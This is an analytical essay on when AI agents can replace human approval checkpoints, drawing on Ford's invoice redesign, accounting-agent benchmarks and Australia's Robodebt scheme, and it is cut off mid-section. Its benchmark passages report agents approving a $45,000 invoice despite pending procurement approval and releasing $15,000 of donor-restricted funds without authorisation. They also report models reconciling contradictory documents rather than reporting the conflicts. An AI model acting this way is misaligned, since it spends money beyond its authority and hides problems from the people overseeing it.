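# When AI agents can replace human checkpoints in knowledge work

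## What approval steps do and when one is worth its cost

In office work, a checkpoint is a point where work stops until someone or something approves, rejects or corrects it. For example, an employee who needs a $2,000 laptop fills in a purchase request. Her manager signs to confirm that she needs it, an accountant that the department has money left, and a purchasing officer that the supplier and price are in order. Each signature takes a couple of minutes, but the laptop may take two weeks because the form sits in someone's inbox for nearly all of that time. Invoices, insurance claims, medical images and software changes go through similar steps, and organisations have been removing or automating some of them for decades.

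The newer option is to hand the step to an AI agent, an AI system that gathers information and takes actions towards a goal over several steps. An agent with the right access could look up the age of the employee's present laptop, read the department's budget, compare the quoted price with the supplier's contract and place the order. How safely it can do so without a person depends a good deal on verifiability, which is how easily and reliably one can tell whether an output is right. Anyone can check in seconds that the price matches the contract, but it is harder to establish that the employee needs the laptop. Auditability is a separate property. It is how well an outsider can later reconstruct from the record who decided what, and on what evidence. A decision can be right with no record of who authorised it, or fully documented and still wrong.

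### Four jobs of a checkpoint

On the form the three signatures look alike, but they do different jobs, and one signature often does several at once.

The accountant's signature is mostly a way to bring facts together. The manager cannot open the ledger that holds the budget, so the accountant looks up one number and copies it onto the form, which takes hardly any judgment. Fragmented data are facts like these, which are all necessary for one decision but are held in separate systems, documents or people's heads.

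The purchasing officer, by contrast, may notice that the employee has picked the wrong model or typed 12 where she meant 2. This is a check for errors. Its miss rate is the share of faulty items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound items it stops.

Checkpoints also deter fraud. Most organisations apply some form of separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a transaction or change may not also approve it. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, requires managers to consider assigning three duties to different people: authorising a transaction, holding the money or goods, and doing the accounting. An employee who could order laptops, receive them and write them off could easily steal them. GAO acknowledges that separation cannot rule out such theft,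 since two employees can collude. For offices too small to divide the work, it suggests substitutes such as an extra review of key processes, checks on randomly selected transactions and periodic counts of assets.

Finally, a signature makes someone accountable. If the laptop turns out to be a gift for the manager's son, the form shows that the manager approved it. GAO expects agencies to enforce this responsibility through appraisals and disciplinary action, and when an agency contracts work out, its management still answers for whether the controls over that work are effective. There seems little reason to treat an AI agent differently from a contractor here. Nobody can discipline the software, so a person in the organisation has to answer for the decision to use it and for the limits on what it may approve.

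Better data completely removes the need for only the fact-gathering job. Once the ledger and the request form share a database, the software can show the remaining budget next to the price, and the accountant no longer needs to sign unless the signature also served another purpose. This was the core of the management writer Michael Hammer's case in 1990 for abolishing such steps instead of computerising them. Better data also helps catch errors, because some become obvious when two records appear side by side, but sharing a database doesn't correct a wrong entry. Letting a clerk see every company record doesn't reduce the risk of fraud if that clerk has sole charge of payments, and may increase it. Having all the facts also doesn't determine who is accountable for the decision.

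### Information and hierarchy

Organisation theorists explained why firms need fact-gathering steps long before anyone proposed giving those steps to AI. Jay Galbraith argued in *Organization Design* (1974) that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people must exchange during it. An organisation can write rules in advance for predictable cases. Other cases go up to a manager who sees more than one department's affairs, and managers become a bottleneck when too many cases reach them. Galbraith described two broad solutions. An organisation can reduce the information it needs, either by tolerating slack, such as spare stock and longer deadlines, or by giving one team everything it needs for a task. Or it can increase the information it can handle, through better information systems or direct contact between departments.

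All four remedies would apply to the laptop. The two-week wait is slack, and giving the manager her own equipment budget makes her team self-contained. Linking the ledger to the form is an information system, the only one of the four remedies that involves new technology. A phone call to the accountant is direct contact.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models how organizations use expertise when learning to solve problems and asking others for help both take time and effort. In the model's efficient arrangement, front-line workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who handle rarer ones and pass the hardest cases up again. Escalation, in which an automated check settles routine cases and leaves the others to a person, follows the same pattern. In Garicano's model, front-line workers solve more problems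 themselves when knowledge becomes easier to acquire, but they ask for help more often and need to know less when communication becomes easier. An AI agent could have either effect, depending on whether it answers an employee's question or only routes it to an expert faster.

Both theories are about people who want the right outcome but lack the information or skill to reach it. Neither explains separation of duties, which exists because some people want the wrong outcome.

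### Zhao's thesis about AI agents

A recent argument for removing human checkpoints starts from the same concern with information. In *Steam, Steel, and Infinite Minds*, published on 23 December 2025, Ivan Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of the workplace-software company Notion, asks why AI agents had changed programming so much more than other desk work. He says his co-founder now rarely writes code and instead directs three or four coding agents at once, leaving them tasks before lunch or bed.

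Zhao gives two reasons for the gap. The first is that other knowledge work is more fragmented than programming. A programmer's tools and materials tend to be in one place, whereas an agent drafting a product brief would need chat threads, a strategy document, last quarter's figures from a dashboard, and details that only a long-serving colleague remembers. At present "humans are the glue", copying and pasting between browser tabs. The second is that other knowledge work is harder to verify. Code either passes or fails its tests, and AI developers use that signal to train their models. The tests also give people reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) some evidence of whether it works. Zhao sees no comparable test for good project management or a good strategy memo, so people still have to supervise.

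Zhao thinks that once those two problems are solved, having a person in every loop becomes a hindrance. He compares that person to the flag bearer under Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, who had to walk ahead of a motor vehicle to clear the road, a requirement Parliament repealed in 1896. He writes that people should supervise "from a leveraged point" and that a decision that used to need three levels of approval might soon take minutes.

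Zhao's comparison shows that the flag bearer slowed the car to walking pace, but he gives no figure for how many people and horses the flag bearer kept from harm, which we would need to judge whether the law was foolish. His two conditions are also narrower than his conclusion. Consolidated context helps with gathering facts, and verifiable results help with catching errors, but he does not discuss fraud or who answers for a decision that no person made. He does allow that organisations will "lose some legibility" as they gain speed, which comes close to admitting a loss of auditability.

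Zhao's evidence from Notion is also of limited help. More than 700 agents work alongside the company's 1,000 employees, and the tasks he lists for them include taking meeting notes, fielding IT requests, logging customer feedback, helping new staff with their benefits and writing weekly status reports. Nearly all of this is collecting information and passing it on, and none of it is approving a payment or signing off a product. Zhao also sells software that brings a company's documents together, so the diagnosis suits his business, though that does not make it wrong. The way to test it is to look at organisations that removed a person from a check, and at what happened to errors, fraud and responsibility afterwards.

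### The cost rule

To judge such a case one has to count both sides. Let e be the share of items that are faulty, d the share of those faults that the check catches (one minus the miss rate), and L the loss from each fault that gets through. Let c be the cost of checking one item, including the cost of delay, f the false-alarm rate, and H the cost of a false alarm. A check is worth having when

e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·H

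The left side is the loss the check prevents on an average item. The right side is the cost of looking at every item and of wrongly stopping some sound ones.

Suppose, using invented but not unrealistic numbers, that 2% of purchase requests are faulty and that each false alarm costs $50 in emails and lost time. A human reviewer costs $4 per request, catches 60% of the faults and wrongly stops 1% of sound requests. An automated check costs 10 cents per request, catches 50% of the faults and wrongly stops 2% of sound requests. If a fault that gets through costs L dollars, the reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.012 × L per request and costs $4.49, including 49 cents for false alarms. The automated check prevents 0.010 × L and costs $1.08, including 98 cents for false alarms. The automated check is therefore worth having once a fault costs more than $108, while the reviewer is worth having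 only once a fault costs more than about $374.

If the organisation can have only one of the two, the machine is a better choice than the person until L passes about $1,705, although it misses more faults and raises twice as many false alarms. The person catches two more faults in every thousand requests but costs $3,410 more per thousand, or $1,705 for each extra catch. Most of the machine's advantage comes from the $4 of reviewer time per request. If a review took only 50 cents' worth of time, the person's total cost would be 99 cents per request, and the person would be the better choice at any value of L.

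L is often smaller than the price on the form. If the employee orders the wrong laptop, she can send it back, and the loss is some postage and a few days. If the company pays a fake supplier who then disappears, it loses the whole sum. The share of requests that are faulty matters just as much. If a better form cut that share from 2% to 0.2%, the human reviewer would be worth the cost only if the average loss per fault were above about $3,750, ten times the earlier figure. A checkpoint that was worth its cost when records were bad can easily stay in place after it no longer is, because the reviewer still finds a fault now and then.

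Many organisations lack the knowledge to apply the rule. They can easily count a reviewer's rejections, but they can't count the faults the reviewer missed until somebody finds them by other means. Where no one can tell a good result from a bad one even afterwards, as with Zhao's strategy memo, e and d are guesses, so the rule's answer is a guess too. How easily results can be verified therefore affects how well an organisation can judge the check, as well as the work.

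The rule also treats e as fixed, but deterrence changes it. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured this effect in a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, comparing the villages' official accounts with engineers' independent estimates of what each road should have cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the missing money by about eight percentage points, and the working-paper version estimates that this saved more than enough to justify the audits. Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring had little effect on average. Counting only what the auditors caught would have left out most of the audits' benefit, because they prevented much of the theft.

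The calculation can also include deterrence. Suppose 3% of purchase requests would be faulty without review, and the prospect of review lowers this to 2%. With a human reviewer, 0.8% of requests are faults that get through, compared with 3% without one. The reviewer now saves 0.022 × L per request instead of 0.012 × L, and is worth having once a fault costs about $204, rather than $374. If an organisation removed the step because the reviewer "hardly ever finds anything", the share of requests that go through with faults would later rise from 0.8% to 3%.

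Deterrence does not always need a checkpoint, since the Indonesian audits did not hold up each payment for an official's signature. Authorities disagree on whether to check before or after. GAO tells agencies to put prevention first, because recovering money after a wrong payment is expensive and sometimes impossible. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, in which Oriana Bandiera and colleagues summarise their field experiment with procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and that officials should have more freedom to buy, with rigorous audits afterwards. The cost rule suggests why both can be right. Checking afterwards avoids the delay in c, and it suits losses that the organisation can reverse or punish. But it works only if the record is good enough to audit, since an auditor who arrives six months later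 has nothing else to go on.

Answerability fits the cost-benefit calculation least well. GAO warns that "cost alone is not an acceptable reason to avoid implementing internal controls", and the law may require a named person to decide regardless of the result. An organization can still use the calculation to estimate what that requirement costs.

### Approvals in series

The rule so far deals with one signature, but the laptop request needed three. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses what happens when an organisation combines several people who all make mistakes. In one arrangement, a "hierarchy", one reviewer screens every project and forwards those she approves to a second reviewer, who must also approve them. In the other, a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects can go to the other, and either can approve it. If each reviewer passes a project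 with probability p, the hierarchy passes it with probability p², and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

If two reviewers each pass 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, requiring both approvals passes 81% of the good projects and 4% of the bad. Letting either approve passes 99% of the good and 36% of the bad. Requiring a second approval therefore stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. In a May 1985 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz describe a direct drawback of extra checks, the reviewers' time, and an indirect one, the good projects rejected. If reviewers never made mistakes, both arrangements would give the same results.

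Sah and Stiglitz show that the case for letting either reviewer approve a project, rather than requiring both, gets stronger as the incoming projects get better. With the reviewers above, and with a bad project losing as much as a good one earns, letting either approve is better once more than 64% of projects are good. The share of good purchase requests is usually far higher than that. Out of 10,000 requests of which 2% are bad, a second required signature turns away 882 more good requests and stops 32 more bad ones, so even with free reviewers it makes sense only if a bad request costs at least about 28 times what a good one is worth. A third signature turns away another 794 good requests and stops about six more bad ones, which raises that threshold to about 124 times. In practice, rejected employees often fill in the form again, so turning away a good request loses less than these figures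 assume, but each added signature is still harder to justify than the last.

These figures assume that the reviewers err independently. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the organisation pays for a second review that catches nothing new. Even a conscientious second reviewer may judge from a summary, and Sah and Stiglitz stress that people never communicate perfectly what they know, so some information is lost on the way up. They also distinguish a tighter reviewer, who passes fewer projects of every kind, from a more discriminating one, who is better at telling good from bad. Telling staff to be stricter makes them tighter, while better information can make them more discriminating, which is another reason to repair the data before adding a reviewer. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), they argued that enough reviewers in a suitable arrangement could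 in principle decide perfectly, provided that each did better than chance, but the cost of so many reviewers stands in the way.

Their two arrangements also apply to combining a machine with a person. If a person reviews everything the machine has passed, a request needs both approvals. If the machine's approval is final and a person reviews only what it has flagged, either can approve a request. The results below use the reviewer and the machine from the purchasing example and again assume independent errors.

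| Arrangement | Faults caught | Sound requests stopped | Checking cost per request | Worth having when a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50% | 2% | $0.10 | $108 |
| Person alone | 60% | 1% | $4.00 | $374 |
| Person reviews only what the machine flags | 30% | 0.02% | $0.22 | $38 |
| Person reviews everything the machine passes | 80% | 2.98% | $3.98 | $340 |

When the person and the machine can be combined, the person alone is never the best choice. For faults that cost between $38 and about $213, it is best for the person to review only what the machine flags, because clearing a false alarm then costs $4 of attention instead of $50 of trouble. Between $213 and about $727, the machine alone is best. Above $727, it is best for the person to check everything the machine has passed. The $1,705 threshold therefore applies only to a manager who must choose between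 the person and the machine. The $727 threshold depends heavily on the two catching faults independently. If the person catches every fault that the machine catches and only a few others, the second check raises the share of faults caught by 10 percentage points instead of 30, and is worth its cost only for faults that cost more than about $2,180.

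## Ford's supplier invoices and the cost of separate records

In the early 1980s, Ford had more than 500 people in its North American accounts payable department, which pays suppliers. The American car industry was in a depression, and Ford's managers thought that better procedures and new computers would let them cut the department by about 20%. Then they looked at the Japanese carmaker Mazda, which did the same work with five people. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as big as it should be. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, uses Ford's response as a main example of how a company can abolish a check by changing how it keeps records.

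### Three-way matching, before and after

Under the old process, Ford's purchasing department sent accounts payable a copy of each purchase order. When the parts arrived, the receiving department sent a copy of its receiving document. The supplier sent an invoice. A clerk then compared the documents on 14 items of data, and if everything agreed, Ford paid. This check, which accountants call a three-way match, establishes that the company ordered the goods, that they arrived, and that the supplier is charging the agreed price.

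The clerks spent most of their time on documents that didn't match. For each mismatch, someone had to hold up the payment, investigate and produce more paper. When many items have to match, mismatches are common even if each item is fairly reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each item has a 1% chance of not matching, independently of the others. About 13% of deliveries will have at least one mismatch if there are 14 items to match, compared with about 3% if there are three.

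Ford called the new process "invoiceless processing". A buyer entered the order in a shared database and sent no copies to anyone. When a delivery arrived, the receiving clerk looked for the order on a terminal at the loading dock. If the order was there, the clerk accepted the goods and recorded the receipt. Otherwise, the clerk sent the goods back. The computer compared the part number, unit of measure and supplier code on the order and the receipt, then prepared a check for accounts payable to send. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. At least one supplier kept printing them because its own accounting depended on them, then threw them away.

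Where Ford introduced this process, it cut staff by 75% instead of the planned 20%. The same cut across all 500 jobs would leave about 125 people, still 25 times Mazda's five but close to the roughly 100 that Ford's own comparison implied. Helping the clerks investigate faster could hardly have done as much, because most of their work came from keeping the same facts in three places. Ford had always paid when it received the invoice, a rule nobody had written down. Once it paid on receiving the goods, clerks no longer had to match an invoice to the other two documents.

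The three items don't include price or quantity. Presumably the price now comes only from the order and the quantity only from the receipt, so the computer has nothing to compare them with. That prevents mismatches but also removes a chance to catch mistakes. If a buyer types $19 for a part that costs $16, there is no invoice to check the entry against. Suppliers will complain if Ford underpays them but may not report an overpayment. Hammer reports that Ford's financial information became more accurate, but he doesn't count wrong payments before or after the change, so the new check's miss rate is unknown.

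### The separation that stayed

Ford still had one person order the goods and another confirm that they had arrived. A buyer who invented an order for a friend's company would get nothing unless a clerk at the dock also recorded goods that never came, and the clerk could not trigger a payment without an order in the database. Ford could stop matching paper records by hand because that step only brought facts together, and the separation of duties did not depend on it.

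But the buyer's entry now mattered more, because it included the address for the check. A company that copied Ford would be wise to have someone other than the buyer control suppliers' payment details.

The redesign also required the dock clerks to learn to use the terminals and to decide whether to accept each delivery, a decision they had not made before. The dock is a better place for this check because the clerk can look at the goods while the truck is still there. An accounts payable clerk who finds the same discrepancy weeks later has only documents to examine.

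### One case manager instead of 19 people

Hammer's other main example, the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, went further than Ford. Its life insurance applications passed through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. Most of that was waiting. Hammer mentions another insurer where an application spent 22 days in process and staff worked on it for 17 minutes, which is under 0.2% of the time even counting only eight hours a day.

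Mutual Benefit Life gave each application to a single case manager, who handled it from arrival until the company issued the policy. The case manager's workstation gave access to the company's systems and ran an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. For hard cases, the case manager could consult a senior underwriter or a doctor but kept control of the decision. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days. The company eliminated 100 field office jobs, and case managers could handle more than twice the previous volume of new applications.

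In this case, much of the separation between people disappeared along with the paperwork. Hammer reasonably argues that accountability becomes unclear when many people handle the work, whereas a single case manager is clearly responsible for the result. But his figures concern speed and volume. A badly judged life insurance policy may not cost the insurer anything for decades, and he doesn't say whether the case managers judged risks as well as the 19 people had.

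Hammer thinks companies designed such processes because information was once hard to move. Copies, forms and reconciliations made up for this "information poverty", and companies later built the same steps into their computer systems even though information had become easy to move. He tells managers to ask why each step exists. For example, he asks whether a manager's signature on a purchase request is "a control mechanism or a decision point". If the manager is deciding how to spend the department's money, better records will help her decide but won't replace her. If she is only checking that someone else's choice follows the rules, a cheaper control may be enough. Hammer also asks what would happen if she saw only requests above $500, or none.

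One manufacturer in his article had come close to trying this. Cheap, routine purchases made up about 35% of its orders, and processing them often cost more than the goods. The company let departments order directly from approved suppliers on a bank credit card, and at the end of each month it compared the bank's list of transactions with its own accounts. This comparison was still a control, but it came after the purchase and covered sums the company could afford to lose.

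### How often reengineering failed

Hammer was a consultant who sold this kind of redesign, which he called reengineering, and he chose his own examples. strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering* says the consulting firm he worked with collected "workflow redesign anecdotes", including Ford's. According to the article, at least 70% of reengineering projects made things worse, and from 1995 onwards Hammer and two other founders of the movement publicly apologised for forgetting about people.

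There is little evidence for the 70% figure. By the time Hughes examined five published versions of the claim in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, it covered organisational change in general. Hughes found no valid and reliable evidence for it. Shearman & Sterling's *Do 70% of Change Initiatives Really Fail?* traces the number to a 1993 book by Hammer and James Champy, who offered 50% to 70% as "our unscientific estimate". Nobody seems to know the true rate, although there were many projects to study. A 1994 survey cited by Balachandran in *Business Process Reengineering* found that 69% of US companies had some reengineering under way.

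Individual cases are more informative, and some had mixed results. The telephone company Pacific Bell redesigned how it provided Centrex, a phone service for businesses. According to *The Reality of Business Reengineering* (1996), the regions that adopted a version of the new design cut costs by 36% to 50% and errors by at least 20%, which was less than the company had planned but still a large gain. Pacific Bell later announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. Thomas Davenport, another of the movement's founders, who was consulting there, recalled in the strategy+business article that the company was far from knowing how many people the new processes would need.

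The closest parallel to Ford is Mobil Oil Australia. It was still processing invoices even though it already had SAP, software that lets purchasing and accounting share records. *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle* (2006) reports that the company then redesigned the work, largely eliminated invoices, and cut the staff who paid accounts by almost 75%, the same share as at Ford. Installing a shared database was not enough to remove the old check, because someone still had to notice that it no longer had a purpose.

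### A shared record or an agent that gathers the records

Ford fixed its fragmented data by keeping one record that everyone used. An AI agent makes it practical to leave the records where they are instead, because the agent can collect and compare them for each decision. It could read the invoice in an email, look up the order in the purchasing system and find the receipt in the warehouse's spreadsheet.

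The main attraction of using an agent is that nobody else has to change anything. Ford was an important enough customer to tell suppliers to stop sending invoices, but a company with 30 employees usually is not. Many companies also have systems that they acquired with other businesses or cannot afford to replace. For them, an agent may be the only affordable way to bring together facts held in separate records.

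The disadvantage is that the agent does the job the clerk used to do. The records still disagree as often as before, and the agent has to work out which is right for each invoice, with some chance of error. Hammer would probably have called this "paving the cow paths", his phrase for using computers to speed up a process that should be eliminated. A shared record has a weakness too, because one wrong entry misleads everyone who relies on it. Neither an agent nor a shared record can supply a fact that no record contains, and a missing fact was the problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

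*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of an agent that gathers the right facts and still approves an invoice it should not. The agent is checking a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. Its outdated instructions treat anything under $50,000 as routine, but the company's current policy requires the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000. The agent finds the purchase order, sees that the amounts agree and concludes that the three-way match is satisfied, even though the record it has just read lists procurement's approval as pending. Matching amounts do not show that the right person has agreed to the purchase. A fixed rule in the payment system that blocks any order with a pending approval would have stopped the payment whatever the agent concluded.

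Records can also change while the agent is working. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a task in which the agent must match six supplier invoices line by line and post only those that agree with both the order and the receipt. In one version, a correction for rejected units arrives when the agent first opens a receipt, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. In another, the accounting system returns only "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to check the ledger to learn what happened. At Ford, a clerk settled the first problem at the dock before the computer prepared a check.

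### Accountants working with AI

Much of the measured evidence on AI in this area concerns bookkeeping more broadly, where someone has to assign each transaction to the right account and reconcile the accounts at the end of the month. The best field study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI-based accounting software.

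Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not, although CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. Heavy users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry. AI users also finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) puts their finish at about 14 days after the end of the month, compared with nearly 22 for non-users.

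Choi and Xie acknowledge that they compared people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, and well-run firms may be quicker both to adopt software and to close their books. They therefore also ran a small experiment, randomly assigning AI help. Participants who received it categorised transactions faster and more accurately, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from the software.

The study is less encouraging about people as a check on the AI. The software gives each suggestion a confidence score, meant to show accountants where to look harder. Yet MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants still tend to follow the AI when it suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants step in when the confidence falls,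 while junior staff are more likely to accept even suggestions flagged as uncertain.

*Learning from Accountants* (2026) makes the common recommendation that AI assign routine invoices to accounts while accounts payable clerks concentrate on complex ones, guided by confidence scores and explanations. This is a sensible form of escalation, but it relies on clerks disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. If an employer gives the reviewing to its most junior staff because it looks easy, their check may add very little to the software's.

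### Agents working alone

Agents do best on single transactions. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that five general-purpose models beat outsourced accountants at categorising 2,000 transactions in a 2026 test by Digits, which sells accounting software. Digits' own product came first, so the ranking is somewhat suspect, but Choi and Xie's experiment makes the result for the other companies' models plausible.

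Keeping a company's books for months is harder than matching invoices. In 2025 the research group Penrose had AI models close a real business's books month after month and compared the results with a certified accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the models' balances were within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but then drifted away. Each month starts from the previous month's closing balances, so a mistake in January remains in June unless someone finds it. Matching invoices is less exposed to this problem because each invoice is mostly a separate case, so an agent that wrongly approves one loses that payment but can still judge the next one correctly.

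More recent models still struggle with a full month-end task. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the grading criteria. The best model in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. When each model tried each task eight times, none got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight tries. The researchers had picked tasks on which three leading models scored poorly, so these figures understate how well agents would do on ordinary bookkeeping.

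Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models and found that most were reasoning errors. None came from misusing the software tools, and the models could usually find the right documents. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. As in the $45,000 invoice example, the agent had found a relevant document but misjudged whose permission it needed.

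An agent's record can be wrong even when its numbers are right. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked six models to turn bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements into accounting entries and a balance sheet, citing the documents behind each entry. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. In further tests of one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citation barely helped. An auditor checking those entries would find that the cited documents did not support them.

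Tumpati and colleagues also tested a simple check, a program that recalculated the balance sheet from each model's own entries and showed the model any discrepancies. This raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. But some bundles contained contradictory documents, and the right response was to report the problem and produce no balance sheet. With the check, the share of these contradictions that smaller models correctly identified fell by 13 to 52 percentage points. Perhaps a model told to make its totals agree is more inclined to reconcile conflicting documents than to report the conflict. For a company paying invoices, the more accurate totals would not make up for the missed contradictions, because the purpose of checking invoices is to report mismatches.

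A fixed program may be the better tool for the comparison itself. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted defects in the tax filings and supporting documents of synthetic Brazilian companies and priced mistakes much as the cost rule does: the expected fine for a missed defect, and 250 reais of professional time for a false alarm. With clean scans, their strongest set of fixed rules lost an average of 108 reais per company, against 5,699 for the best AI agent. With badly degraded scans, the rules lost 4,937 and the agent 5,986. Most of the rules' advantage disappeared because the program could no longer read the pages.

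Fixed rules also break easily. When Theodoro and Theodoro changed the date format on delivery stamps, the rules missed all 15 planted defects that depended on it, while an agent found all 15. A new rule would have fixed this, but only after someone noticed the problem. Adding an agent to the rules was not clearly an improvement, though. In a later set of 60 companies, adding one caught nine more defects but raised 123 more false alarms, so it saves money on average only if a false alarm costs less than about 581 reais.

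In the cheapest arrangement Theodoro and Theodoro measured, the AI model only transcribed the scanned pages, and fixed rules did the comparison. It cost less than the rules-plus-agent combination for 54 of the 60 companies and more for none. The researchers call the results from this later set exploratory because one of their own checks on the scoring failed. If the finding holds up on real documents, a company that cannot make its suppliers change could still get much of what Ford got by using AI to turn the suppliers' paper into a usable record and an ordinary program to do the matching.

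## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the fact its data lacked

Ford could leave its matching to a computer because the order and the receipt together contained everything it needed to pay a supplier. In July 2015 the Australian government began using a computer to check for welfare overpayments by matching two sets of records, but those records did not contain everything it needed to decide whether someone had been overpaid. By the time it stopped in November 2019, it had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion (all amounts are in Australian dollars) from about 433,000 people, and had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a first settlement with the people affected.

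Robodebt was a fixed rule, not an AI agent, so it could not look for evidence or notice that a case was unusual. It is still relevant to agents because the government removed a human check on the theory that linked data had made the check unnecessary.

### What the officers had been doing

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. Employers reported earnings to the tax office, but only as a total for a period of employment, which they could give simply as the financial year.

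Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described the old procedure in its report's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. A mismatch only started an investigation. Officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed payment information. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

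That left many mismatches that nobody had looked at. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 of them from three financial years, which would have taken the officers about 43 years at their old pace. The government expected these reviews to save $1.1 billion gross, or roughly $1,270 per mismatch. The reviews made up most of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

To handle so many cases, the department had the software do the comparison and sent each person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If the person did not reply, agreed with the figure or failed to explain the difference, the software divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the department treated the reduction as an overpayment and demanded it back,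 often with a 10% penalty. It could take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

### Two people with the same records

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Tax office records show $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (an invented rate), the software calculates that she was overpaid $450 each time. She owes nothing, but she gets a demand for $5,850 plus a $585 penalty.

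Now suppose her neighbour earns $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, claims benefits during the last 13 and falsely reports zero income. He does owe $5,850. But the tax office also has a record of $26,000 in income for him, and Human Services also has 13 reports of zero. The two people's records are identical, so no program could use them to determine which person owes money.

The two cases differ in how much the person earned each fortnight. The tax office did not have that information, and Human Services had only the recipient's own statement, which was in doubt. When officers called recipients and wrote to employers, they were collecting a fact that neither database contained, although their work looked like comparing records. Joining the databases replaced only the comparison.

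Exact employment dates would have cleared the woman by placing all $26,000 in the fortnights before she claimed, but they would not have helped a casual worker whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuited to students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The online form could make matters worse. It would have shown the woman her total of $26,000 for the year and asked whether it was right. It was, so she might well have confirmed it. According to the Royal Commission, people who confirmed their total got no warning that the department would use their answer to average their income and raise a debt.

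### Who had to do the checking

The department saved its officers' time partly by giving their work to recipients, who were in a much worse position to do it. An officer could legally require an employer to provide pay records, but a former employee could only ask, and some employers had gone out of business. The scheme reached back about five years, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

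In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department, and some of the others had probably moved since they last claimed a benefit. The department went ahead with a system that treated silence as agreement. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online version.

In the cost rule, c is the cost of checking an item and H is the cost of a false alarm. The scheme made c look very small because recipients now did most of the checking in their own time, and they also bore most of H. A department that counts only its own costs will find almost any check of this kind worthwhile. Robodebt's accounts were even more misleading because money collected from someone who owed nothing looked like a saving. The false-alarm rate remains unknown. The class action ended in settlements, so no court had to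 determine how many of the 433,000 people had been overpaid.

The damage began with the decision to accept an average as proof, and an officer who follows that rule makes the same errors as the software. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts a manual programme as the scheme's first version. Officers handled those cases, but they still relied on the tax office's figure if the recipient didn't respond. Automation mainly increased the number of people affected. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

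### Warnings and the government's defence

The government had good reason to doubt the scheme before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. Policy staff there added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was concerned in 2014 that the proposal was going forward without testing.

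In February 2015 officials told ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It stated that the plan needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income.

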